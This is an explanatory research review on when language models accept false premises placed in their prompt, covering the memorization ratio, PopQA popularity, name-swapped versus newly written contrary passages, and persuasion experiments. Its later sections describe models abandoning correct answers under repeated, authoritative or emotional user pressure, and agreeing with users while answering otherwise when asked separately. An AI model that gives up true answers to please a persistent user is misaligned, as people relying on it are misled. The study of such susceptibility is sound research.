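# Fact popularity and evidence coherence as predictors of whether language models accept contrary premises

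## Stored knowledge, contrary text and how acceptance is counted

A large language model can answer a factual question from facts stored in its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or from text in the prompt. Search assistants rely heavily on the prompt, where they place fetched documents before the user's question. The two sources usually agree. When they disagree, the model may return the answer from training or the answer in the text, and researchers have tried since about 2021 to predict which. Much of their work concerns two predictors, the popularity of the fact and the coherence of the contrary text.

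Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the question "What is the capital of the Kingdom of France?" in their experiments for *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. With nothing else in the prompt, the answer is Paris. An experimenter can then put a false sentence before the question, such as "Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France" (Néma is a town in Mauritania), or a full paragraph making the same claim. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a paragraph that opens with that sentence and goes on to mention a royal palace, museums, galleries, businesses and an official government website that lists Néma as the capital. The question and the model stay the same in all three versions, so a change in the answer suggests that the added text caused it.

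*Parametric memory* is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone. *Context* is text in the prompt before or with the question, such as a retrieved passage. The *memory answer* is the answer a model gives without context (Paris), and the *contrary answer* is the different answer that the context supports (Néma). A *contrary passage* is a context that supports the contrary answer, which Xie and colleagues call "counter-memory". A *bare assertion* is a sentence that states the contrary answer without any reason or detail. A model *accepts* the contrary text when it gives the contrary answer, and the term refers only to this output, not to belief.

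### When the memory answer is wrong, or missing

A memory answer can be false. One model in the same experiments answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the 1963 film *The Cardinal*. The contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so the model should have accepted it. False memory answers were common in 2023. Xie and colleagues tested models without context on a set of questions that included many obscure subjects. GPT-4 answered 50.8% correctly and 48.7% wrongly, while Llama2-7B, a much smaller model, answered 75.9% wrongly.

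The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) traces disagreements between context and memory to two main causes. The first is that the world has changed since training, so the context is right. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of a model that learned that Argentina were the men's football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. The second is that someone has put misinformation into the context, so memory is right. Xu and colleagues conclude that relying blindly on either source is undesirable. Judging whether a high acceptance rate is good or bad therefore requires knowing whether the context or memory was right.

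A model may also have no stored answer for the prompt to displace. Fouilhé and colleagues asked their models for facts without any contrary text and found that the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the test. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, the result should not count as evidence of persuasion, because the model had not recalled a different answer.

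Xie and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They discarded questions to which a model replied "Unknown" (11% of them for ChatGPT). They also asked each model to write out the background to its answer, then put that text into the prompt and repeated the question. If the answer changed, they treated the memory as not firm and dropped the question. The share of answers that changed ranged from 2.3% for Llama2-70B to 16.6% for Vicuna-33B.

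The earlier paper *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) used a looser filter. It kept only questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, so a model could pass by reading the passage instead of recalling the fact.

The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts conflicts into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned. In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of text in the prompt contradict each other, as when a search returns an old page and a new one. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's stored knowledge is inconsistent, and its answer changes with the phrasing of the question. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, attributes this to contradictory statements in the training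 data. The first two kinds bear directly on whether a model accepts contrary text, while the third matters mainly as a reason why some answers from memory are unsteady to begin with. Inter-context conflict is relevant because the prompt may contain a supporting passage as well as the contrary one. In that set-up, Xie and colleagues reported confirmation bias, with models favouring the passage that agreed with memory.

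### Popularity and PopQA

To test whether models are less likely to accept contradictions of well-known facts, researchers need a measure of how well known a fact is. The usual one comes from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022). The questions are based on Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the film *Black*, director, Sanjay Leela Bhansali. The researchers sampled triples for 16 relations, including occupation, author, director and capital, and wrote one question template for each relation. The template for director turns the example above into "Who was the director of Black?" They gave better-known subjects extra weight in the sampling because obscure ones would otherwise have made up most of the set.

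A question's popularity is the number of monthly page views of its subject's Wikipedia article. The dataset's page on Hugging Face also lists page views for the answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) split 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by popularity. Subjects had 27 to 373 monthly views in the lowest group, 379 to 2,864 in the middle group and 2,893 to 492,490 in the highest. Because the range is so wide, analysts usually work with the logarithm of page views, which treats a step from 100 to 1,000 as equal to a step from 10,000 to 100,000.

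Mallen and colleagues chose page views because they are easy to obtain. Counting a subject's mentions in training text requires software that links names to entities across billions of words, and the makers of many models do not release that text. However, page views record what people look up, which is only a proxy for what the model trained on.

The proxy worked fairly well on the models of 2022. Accuracy without context rose with log popularity for almost every relation, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 (davinci-003) and about 0.1 for the much smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B. GPT-3 answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly. Questions about a subject's country were an exception, with high accuracy at every level of popularity. The researchers suspected that models were guessing these answers from surface clues, such as the form of a name.

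Frequent facts are easier to recall because training reinforces them more often. The model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually followed more likely. A fact that appears ten thousand times produces ten thousand small adjustments in much the same direction, and its varied wordings help the model recall it from differently phrased questions. If a fact appears only three times, later training on other text may undo the few adjustments it produced. When so little is stored, the model tends to give an answer that is common for that type of question. Mallen and colleagues, for example, often got "red" when they asked for a colour.

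Contrary text plausibly displaces a weakly stored answer more easily than a strongly stored one. Measuring accuracy without context cannot test this hypothesis, because it does not show how a model responds to conflicting text. Fouilhé and colleagues also suggest that models with far more training data may store even rare entities firmly, in which case popularity would stop making a difference.

### The memorization ratio

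Longpre and colleagues introduced the measure that much of the literature still uses. Let f_m be the number of replies that give the memory answer and f_c the number that give the contrary answer. The memorization ratio is

$$M = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

A ratio of 100% means that the model never gave the contrary text's answer, and 0% means that it always did. The calculation excludes replies that give neither answer, whether they name a third answer, refuse, or say the matter is uncertain.

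Suppose that a model gives 100 replies, of which 30 keep the memory answer, 60 take the contrary one and 10 do neither. Then M is 30/90, or 33%. It is tempting to conclude that the model accepted the contrary text 67% of the time, but over all replies the figure is 60%. The gap is small here because few replies fell outside the two answers. It can grow, as two variants of the same model show:

| Model | Memory answer | Contrary answer | Neither | M | Acceptance over all replies |
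|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 60 | 10 | 33% | 60% |
| Hedges more on both sides | 20 | 40 | 40 | 33% | 40% |
| Hedges more where it used to keep the memory answer | 10 | 60 | 30 | 14% | 60% |

The second model accepts the contrary answer a third less often than the first but has the same M. The third accepts it just as often as the first, but its M is less than half as high, so a reader who saw only M would call it far more gullible.

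A milder version of this can occur in real data. In one test, Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B a supporting passage, a contrary passage and some irrelevant ones. The model gave the contrary answer 33.6% of the time with one irrelevant passage and 27.8% with three. M rose only from about 65% to 68%, because irrelevant answers replaced most of the lost contrary ones.

Studies differ in how they treat replies that don't clearly give either the memory answer or the contrary one. Longpre and colleagues reported them as a separate category, "Other", which was often large. Xie and colleagues noticed that a free-form reply may contain both answers, so they turned each question into a multiple choice between the memory answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". Jeripity Venkata scored replies as contrary, memory or neither and left the last group out of his main analysis. He then repeated the analysis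 with every "neither" counted first as a memory answer and then as a contrary one. Hedging cannot explain a result that holds in both cases.

Fouilhé and colleagues mostly classified the first few words of a model's reply, but they checked this against a second method, which compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two candidate answers and took the higher. This method allows no third outcome, so a model that would have hedged in conversation is still counted as choosing one of the answers, perhaps by a small margin. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether the same model accepts the same passages without either having made a mistake.

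M also depends on how the question is phrased, not just on the model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the contrary sentence fixed and found that rephrasing the question could change the rate of memory answers by 80 percentage points or more. One phrasing was an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of".

### Four properties of a contrary passage

Researchers often explain acceptance by the "coherence" of the evidence. Used loosely, the word covers at least four properties, and a passage can have some without the others.

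A passage is internally consistent if its parts fit one another and the answer. Xie and colleagues illustrate a failure with a sentence in which they replaced Washington D.C. with London, so that London is the capital of the USA and "has the Washington Monument", a detail that still points to the original answer.

Plausibility is the fit between the passage and everything else the model has learned. The Néma paragraph is internally consistent but absurd. Another of the experimenters' passages is much easier to believe. It names Jeff Dean, a well-known Google engineer, as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, where the memory answer was Demis Hassabis. The difference appears to matter. According to *MillStone* (2025), ConflictBank, which collects 533,000 claims with evidence, found that conflicts which seemed reasonable and lay close to a model's knowledge caused more confusion than explicit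 factual errors. Experiments that draw the wrong answer at random will mix believable answers with absurd ones, which Jeripity Venkata identifies as a confound in studies that use PopQA.

Passages also differ in how much supporting detail they contain. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated the same claim. The passage raised the probability of the contrary answer on all 31 models, by a median of 0.19, with gains ranging from 0.01 to 0.57. To test whether the added length explained this, they also placed an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the one-sentence claim and the question. On the larger Pythia models, this padding had an effect comparable to that of the supporting passage. On other model families, its effect was erratic, and it sometimes lowered the probability of the contrary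 answer strongly. Length alone therefore explains the general result poorly, but it may explain a good part of it for some older models.

Confident wording is the easiest of the four to vary alone, because "X is the capital" and "X might be the capital" have the same content and almost the same length. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) lists weak epistemic stance (language that signals doubt) among the particularly unconvincing ways to express a belief to a model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) quantifies this effect.

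*Position Matters More Than Channel* replaced a hedged note supporting a wrong answer with an assertive one and kept the rest of the text the same. This raised the model's error rate by 16 percentage points when the note gave no reason and by 27 when it included a false rationale. Wording and detail can therefore be separated, but their effects may not be additive. The experiment tested one model in one language, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

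The effects of different textual features can rarely be separated in documents that people wrote for their own purposes. Augenstein reports that models make high use of text from fact-checking sites, likely because the language is assertive and to the point and because the articles discuss the claim directly, with several arguments. Both features occur in the same articles, so how much each contributes cannot be determined from this observation alone.

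## Passages with one name swapped compared with newly written passages

A simple way to make a contrary passage is to replace the answer wherever it appears in a real one. Longpre and colleagues automated this in 2021. Their software picked out questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaced every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage with another entity of the same type, chosen at random from the answers to other questions in the dataset, and left the other words unchanged. For example, it changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

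The main model was T5, a text generator from Google. The researchers trained it further on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries paired with Wikipedia passages, showing it each question with one passage that a search component had fetched. At test time, it received the altered version of a passage that originally contained the answer. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, which they set up to copy its answer out of the passage. Such a model can almost never answer from memory, and its memorization ratio was negligible. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it still gave neither the original nor the substituted answer at least 15% of the time.

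For T5, the ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had occurred in the training questions:

| Test questions | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% |
| Natural Questions, new, answer occurs in the training set | 27.1% |
| Natural Questions, new, answer absent from the training set | 1.5% |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3% |

T5 could pass the filter by reading the original passage, so it may have had no answer in memory for many of the unfamiliar questions. The result therefore may not show that exposure protects a fact from contradiction.

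Larger versions of T5 kept the memory answer more often. On the training questions and the new questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

T5 rarely gave the contrary answer more than half the time, so a low ratio did not mean that it reliably accepted that answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the replies that matched neither answer and found that T5 had invented 47.5% of them. In one passage, the swap replaced "The Crazy Chicken" with "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and T5 answered "the oiled bird".

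### Famous replacements and nonsensical ones

Longpre and colleagues also varied the popularity of the replacement. They sorted the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by page views. For every question whose answer was a person, they made five altered passages, each with a replacement from a different group. On the training questions and on new questions with familiar answers, T5 accepted more popular replacements more often. On new questions with unfamiliar answers, popularity predicted T5's choice much less well. The researchers concluded that the replacement's popularity matters only when the original answer comes from a domain very close to the training data.

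This experiment varied the popularity of the contrary answer, but the popularity hypothesis is about the fact the model has already stored. A general bias towards famous names would produce the same pattern, however firmly the model had stored the original fact.

Replacements of the wrong type had a much larger effect. Where the original answer was a date or number and the replacement was a name, T5 kept the original at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It more often accepted one kind of name in place of another, such as an organisation in place of a person. T5 therefore responded to gross implausibility, but only weakly on questions with unfamiliar answers.

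The ordinary same-type swaps were more often grammatical. Human graders judged 84% of them grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages, and identified the intended answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals. However, grammar is a weak test of coherence. In a passage about the gates of heaven, the program replaced Saint Peter with Mary Quant, the fashion designer, and left her as keeper of the "keys to the kingdom". The sentence is grammatical, but the mention of the keys still suggests Saint Peter.

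### A hundred altered passages

Search-based systems usually read many passages at once. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) therefore repeated the swap with up to 100 retrieved passages per question. Their main model was Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader based on T5 that processes each passage separately and then uses them all to write an answer. They replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it, so nothing in the prompt supported the original. As in the earlier work, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap.

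With 100 passages in both training and testing, the memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With five passages in both, it was 4.8% and 16.9%. These results for Natural Questions show that the number of passages at test time was not the main reason for the fall:

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question at test | Memory answer | Contrary answer | Memorization ratio |
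|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |

A reader trained on 100 passages kept its memory answer in 1.5% of the cases that the ratio counts, even when it saw a single altered passage at test time. A reader trained on one passage did so in 14.1%. The two figures cover somewhat different questions, because each reader had its own set of correct answers, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

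Chen and colleagues attribute this to what the reader model learns about retrieval during training. With one fetched passage per question, the correct answer was present only 48.5% of the time, so the model often had to answer from memory and learned to rely less on the text. With 100 passages, the answer was present 88.7% of the time, and copying it usually worked. Longpre and colleagues had already found the same relationship when training T5 on lower-ranked search results raised its memorization ratio.

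Chen and colleagues concluded that their reader had learned most of its stored knowledge during the further training on questions, not during T5's earlier training on general text. "Memory" in these early experiments therefore largely means recall of a question set. A chat model trained on thousands of documents containing a fact may store it quite differently.

Ready acceptance also does not show that these readers evaluated the passages. Chen and colleagues altered sentences so that they no longer supported the answer, changing "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Given 100 passages with every answer sentence negated, the reader still gave the original answer 71% of the time, and 87% of the time when the verbs were changed to the future tense instead. The readers seem mostly to have picked out a name or date of the right type, and a swapped name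 fits as well as a true one.

### How Xie and colleagues wrote their contrary passages

By 2023, chat models could write a contrary passage from scratch, and Xie and colleagues used this ability to avoid the original details that remain after a name swap. They asked ChatGPT a PopQA question, who composed *Orlando finto pazzo*, and told it to explain its answer. ChatGPT correctly answered Antonio Vivaldi and wrote a background paragraph about a Baroque composer whose opera premiered in Venice in 1714.

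The researchers then chose a contrary answer. Because the memory answer, Vivaldi, was correct, they used the answer to another composer question, Yasunori Mitsuda, who writes music for video games. When a memory answer was wrong, they used the correct answer from PopQA instead. They used a template to turn the contrary answer into a claim, "Yasunori Mitsuda was the composer of Orlando finto pazzo", and asked ChatGPT to write a short piece of realistic evidence for it, allowing it to invent details. In the resulting passage, a director approaches Mitsuda, who spends several months studying Italian opera and has his work performed at La Scala in Milan in 2019. The passage fits Mitsuda and contains none of the material about Vivaldi.

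The researchers then ran two checks. In the first, a separate classifier judged whether the background supported the memory answer and whether the contrary passage supported the contrary answer. The researchers compared its judgements with their own on 200 examples and found it 99% accurate. In the second, they dropped questions on which a model's memory was not firm. Finally, they gave the model the contrary passage and had it choose between Vivaldi, Mitsuda and "Uncertain".

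The checks cut PopQA from 14,267 questions to about 7,950 for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, an open chat model. The check on contrary passages alone halved the Vicuna-33B set, from 7,624. Each model was therefore tested on a different set of questions, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

To test swapped names, Xie and colleagues replaced the correct answer in each background paragraph with a random entity of the same type and presented the result as the only evidence. After reading the sentence in which London has the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the US capital. The same swap in the Vivaldi paragraph would put Mitsuda in the Baroque era, with an opera staged in 1714.

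The models responded very differently to the two kinds of passage. With swapped names, they often kept the memory answer, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. With written passages, all eight models mostly gave the contrary answer. Xie and colleagues plotted these results and described them only qualitatively. Their precise figures come from a related test in which the model saw two written contrary passages and no supporting one:

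| Model | PopQA, memorization ratio | PopQA, "Uncertain" | StrategyQA, memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 0.8% | 13.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 1.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 0.1% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 0.0% | 32.1% |

Because so few PopQA replies were "Uncertain", these ratios imply acceptance rates of about 96% for ChatGPT, 90% for GPT-4 and 83% for PaLM2. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether selfies are more dangerous than the plague in modern times. ChatGPT wrote the contrary passages for these too, yet Vicuna-7B kept its memory answer in 44.9% of the cases counted, so fluent, purpose-written evidence does not produce near-total acceptance on every task. *Task Matters*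 (2025) held a model's knowledge constant, varied the task, and similarly found that conflicting text did substantial harm on knowledge-intensive tasks but little on tasks that needed little knowledge.

### Two figures that later papers quote

Jeripity Venkata reports that the models of Longpre and colleagues ignored the passage about 47% of the time, while those of Xie and colleagues updated their answers about 96% of the time. The 47% looks like a misreading. Chen and colleagues restate the result of Longpre and colleagues as 17% original answers and 47% substitute answers, which gives a memorization ratio of 27%. On these figures, 47% is the share of replies that followed the passage. Jeripity Venkata also subtracts 47% from 96% to get a gap of 49 percentage points, which makes sense only on that reading.

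The 96% matches ChatGPT's result with two written passages but is higher than the results for GPT-4 and PaLM2. The gap between 47% and 96% acceptance is still large, but part of it comes from the reply format. In the 2021 result, 36% of replies were neither the original nor the substitute answer, whereas Xie and colleagues offered three options and their models hardly ever chose "Uncertain". The memorization ratio, which leaves out such replies, is 27% in the 2021 result and 3.7% in Xie and colleagues' result. The models also differed in training and were given different numbers of passages about different questions.

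### Whether coherence explains the difference

The comparison within Xie and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence, because they tested the same models on both kinds of passage. They say only that incoherence "may" be why the swaps failed.

Results across model sizes give their explanation some support. On swapped passages, Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B kept the memory answer more often than the 7B models in the same families. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences. If larger models favored memory answers regardless of coherence, they should also keep them more often on newly written passages, but with two such passages the ratios were similar, at 3.0% for Llama2-70B and 2.6% for Llama2-7B.

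However, Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar size effect using single sentences, which have no leftover details to make them incoherent. They gave each of 31 models a contrary sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and larger models tended to keep the memory answer more often (the rank correlation between size and the rate of memory answers was 0.53). Greater size can therefore increase resistance by itself, and with newly written passages the ratios may be too close to zero for the effect to show.

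The swapped and written passages differed in which questions they covered, as well as in coherence. Xie and colleagues describe the swap as replacing mentions of the correct answer in the model's background paragraph. Taken literally, this limits the swapped passages to questions the model had answered correctly. The written passages also covered questions the model had answered wrongly from memory, and for these the contrary passage supported the truth. Wrong answers made up about half of ChatGPT's PopQA answers before filtering. The written set may therefore have contained more weakly stored facts and more true claims, both of which plausibly make a model more likely to accept the contrary passage.

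Some later evidence suggests that this matters, at least for one model. Jeripity Venkata reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer and then showed it a contrary sentence. The model accepted the sentence 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time when it had been right. The four other models in the test showed no significant difference.

Directness and repetition are harder to dismiss, because both appear in the published examples. ChatGPT's background paragraph on Paris explains why the city "was chosen as the capital" and has fewer than 60 words. The full contrary passage on Néma has nearly 90 words, and it begins and ends by stating outright that Néma is the capital. Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition alone on the Pythia models, a family of open models from 2023. Giving the contrary sentence twice instead of once brought the rate of contrary answers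 to between 85% and 97% at every model size. *Task Matters* also lists repetition among the strategies that increase a model's reliance on context. The ratios in the table above came from tests with two contrary passages, so repetition may have lowered them further.

Length and detail could also contribute. ChatGPT chose the contrary answer 56.7% of the time when a supporting passage stood beside the contrary one, but only 18.8% when Xie and colleagues cut the contrary passage down to its answer. That cut removed both length and detail. Fouilhé and colleagues separated the two by adding a paragraph about plant cells as padding, which raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of contrary answers from 29% to 93% and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 28 percentage points. When they moved the padding in front of the claim, leaving the claim directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B's rate fell to about 41%. The claim's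 position therefore mattered more for that model than the presence of extra text.

The quality checks were also uneven. The classifier removed newly written passages that failed to support the contrary answer, but Xie and colleagues do not describe a matching check on the name-swapped passages, some of which may have supported neither answer clearly. The requirement of a firm memory is unlikely to explain the models' receptiveness. It should, if anything, make acceptance rarer, since a firm answer is presumably harder to displace. But because of this requirement, the results provide little evidence about unsteady answers, the ones a retrieved passage would most often need to correct.

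Earlier experiments also show that models can accept a swapped passage despite details left over from the original. Chen and colleagues' reader had a memorization ratio of 1.5% on single swapped passages after training with 100 passages per question. Longpre and colleagues retrained T5 with added swapped passages, equal in number to about a quarter of the original training set, and its ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The test passages were as incoherent as before, but the models had learned to use them. These readers were trained to extract answers, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 may use clues that T5 ignores. The coherence explanation could therefore still be right, but only for certain kinds of model.

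### Written passages that failed

Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its memory answer despite a newly written contrary passage. They traced 34 of them to ambiguous passages, common sense that the passage could not plausibly overturn, or questions that revealed their own answer. One question asked which sport EuroBasket 1953 plays, and the contrary passage claimed that the basketball tournament had also included cycling. Another passage argued that snow is black but also said that ice crystals reflect all colours equally, "resulting in a white appearance".

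The snow passage is internally inconsistent even though ChatGPT wrote it from scratch, so newly written passages are not always coherent. It is also wildly implausible, and we cannot tell which fault the model responded to. The example of London as the US capital has the same problem. Replacing the Washington Monument with Big Ben would remove the leftover detail, but the claim would still be absurd.

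Other work suggests that plausibility has a separate effect. Chen and colleagues tried more realistic alternatives, such as answers from an outdated copy of Wikipedia or to a slightly different reading of the question, and found that their reader model favored the original answer less. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) confirmed that models generally follow conflicting text on every type of knowledge tested. When told to trust their own knowledge, however, the models held to common sense better than to scientific or other factual knowledge.

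### What a test of coherence alone would need

An experiment to isolate coherence would change only the details that point to the original answer, keeping the claim, the length and the number of assertions fixed. A researcher could replace "Baroque", "Venice" and "1714" in the swapped Vivaldi paragraph with details of similar length that suit Mitsuda. The reverse test would insert a few Vivaldi details into the newly written passage about Mitsuda. If coherence is the cause, the first change should raise acceptance and the second should lower it.

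Recent work comes close to this design but does not use it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a supporting passage swayed every model, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, but they compared it with a single sentence, so length, detail and coherence all increased together. Jeripity Venkata argues that coherence is the main predictor when a model is given only one document, but acknowledges that he did not vary it. In May 2026, he wrote that comparing fluent and swapped passages on the same questions would be a direct test and would strengthen his case.

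His own results suggest that such a test would give different results on current models. He gave five models one contrary sentence per question, with no supporting detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates are at least as high as those Xie and colleagues obtained in 2023 with elaborate passages, so a coherent passage is not necessary for acceptance. They also leave almost no room for coherence to raise acceptance further.

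Incoherence could still lower it, because a swapped passage contains details that may cue the original answer, while a single sentence contains only the claim. Llama 4 Maverick would be useful for this test because it kept its memory answer on 60 of the 450 questions even when it saw only a contrary sentence. It had answered most of those 60 correctly without context. A minority involved absurd claims, such as that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

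## Bare assertions, confident wording and argued claims

Some 2026 models accept a single contrary sentence almost every time it appears in the prompt as context. In autumn 2023, GPT-4 rejected most such sentences when a user asserted them in conversation. That result comes from *The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested five chat models and allows a fairly direct comparison of bare assertions with arguments on factual questions.

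### Repetition and argument in conversation

The Farm dataset (short for "Fact to Misinform") began with 1,500 easy questions that GPT-4 could answer correctly. GPT-4 then wrote a false statement for each question. For example, one question asks whom a whale swallowed in the Bible. The answer is Jonah, and the false statement names Noah. GPT-4 also wrote nine messages supporting each false statement. Three are logical appeals, which offer invented facts and evidence, three are credibility appeals, which rest on the speaker's credentials, and three are emotional appeals, which work on feelings.

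Each conversation opened with the false statement and ran for up to four turns. In the repetition condition, the user repeated the statement up to three more times in the form "I believe ...". In the other conditions, the user sent up to three different appeals of one kind, each ending "Therefore, we have to accept that ...". After every turn, the researchers asked the model the question separately, with "don't know" among the options, and left this check out of the conversation's history. The check was important because, in roughly a quarter to a half of its conversations, ChatGPT agreed with the user at least once while still choosing the right answer when asked separately.

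Averaged over all the questions, the opening statement alone cost the models between 4.1% and 63.4% of their initially correct answers. By the fourth turn, GPT-4 had lost 20.7%, ChatGPT 50.1% and Llama-2-7B 78.2%. For the questions from Natural Questions, the losses by the fourth turn were as follows:

| Model | Repetition | Credibility | Logic | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 15.2% | 16.4% | 8.1% |
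| ChatGPT | 43.4% | 48.5% | 58.7% | 40.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 29.7% | 45.9% | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.7% | 58.3% | 65.1% | 55.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.2% | 85.5% | 88.3% | 83.3% |

Logical appeals changed more than four times as many of GPT-4's answers as repetition did. For Llama-2-7B, the two differed by only nine points because repetition had already changed most of its answers. Across all five models and four sets of questions, logical appeals changed the most answers in 15 of the 20 combinations, and credibility appeals changed the most in the other five.

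Repetition is a slightly unfair stand-in for a bare assertion. The appeals were longer than the repeated sentence, each of the three was different, and "we have to accept" is a more forceful ending than "I believe", all of which could account for some of the gap. The comparison between logical and emotional appeals is cleaner because both had the same number of messages and the same closing formula. Logical appeals were more effective for all five models in the table, by 5 to 18 points, and emotional appeals did slightly worse than plain repetition on ChatGPT, so the content probably mattered. However, "logical" describes only the style of the appeal. For example, the logical appeal for Noah includes the claim that the one whale species able to swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time.

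The figures in the table are for false statements that name a specific wrong answer. Xu and colleagues also tested statements that only deny the right answer. With these, GPT-4 abandoned 50.2% of its answers after logical appeals, compared with 16.4% when the statements named a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a specific falsehood is easier to reject outright. The scoring may also contribute, because a denial leaves the model several wrong options, and choosing any of them counts as abandoning the right answer.

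Emotional pressure can still work in a long exchange. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then asserted it after the user made it a matter of personal trust. One transcript doesn't show how often this happens. It also shows only what the model wrote to the user, and ChatGPT's replies to the user often differed from its answers to a separate question.

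### Adding authority and statistics

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated the Farm procedure on six later models and then added further tactics to the same four kinds of message. For one tactic, a note gave the speaker a supervisory role. For another, GPT-4o rewrote the messages to include statistics. These are the shares of yes-or-no factual questions on which each model went from the right answer to the wrong one within four turns:

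| Model | No added tactic | Supervisor | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 54.7% | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 95.7% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 42.1% | 49.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 39.3% | 44.2% | 33.6% |

Statistics made the messages less effective on four of the six models. The supervisor's role made them more effective on four but much less effective on Mistral 7B. Each figure averages over all four kinds of message, including repetition, so it does not show whether statistics strengthen arguments in particular. Poor statistics may partly explain the result. Huang and colleagues had a person check 900 of the messages, and some contained numbers that contradicted each other. If models respond to such contradictions, adding detail can make a message less effective by making it less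 coherent.

### Nineteen wordings of one false claim

The messages in these persuasion experiments differ in content as well as wording. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* holds the claim fixed and varies its wording. The researchers took 3,462 facts from PopQA, gave each a wrong answer drawn from the same relation, and used templates to express each false claim in 19 ways, producing 65,778 statements. They tested 18 Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters, including both base models and chat versions, which have had further training to act as assistants. They excluded two models from the analysis because they knew too few of the facts.

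After each statement, a model had to answer two yes-or-no questions. Following "The capital of France is London", it counted as accepting the claim only if it said that Paris was not the capital and that London was. The researchers kept only facts that the model had answered correctly both ways without the statement. Their measure, the context-following rate, is one minus the memorization ratio. They ranked the 19 wordings for each model, averaged the ranks over the 16 models and compared the result with random rankings:

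| What varies | Ranked higher than chance | No significant difference | Ranked lower than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Command ("Remember that ..."), supposition ("Suppose ...") | Plain statement, presupposition, "if A, then B" with a true A | Counterfactual, question ("Isn't ...?") |
| Source | Named authority | Hearsay | Another person's belief ("My brother believes ...") |
| Certainty | | "Definitely" | "Might be" |
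| Tone | Child-directed, formal, emotional | Informal, poetic, sarcastic, social media | |

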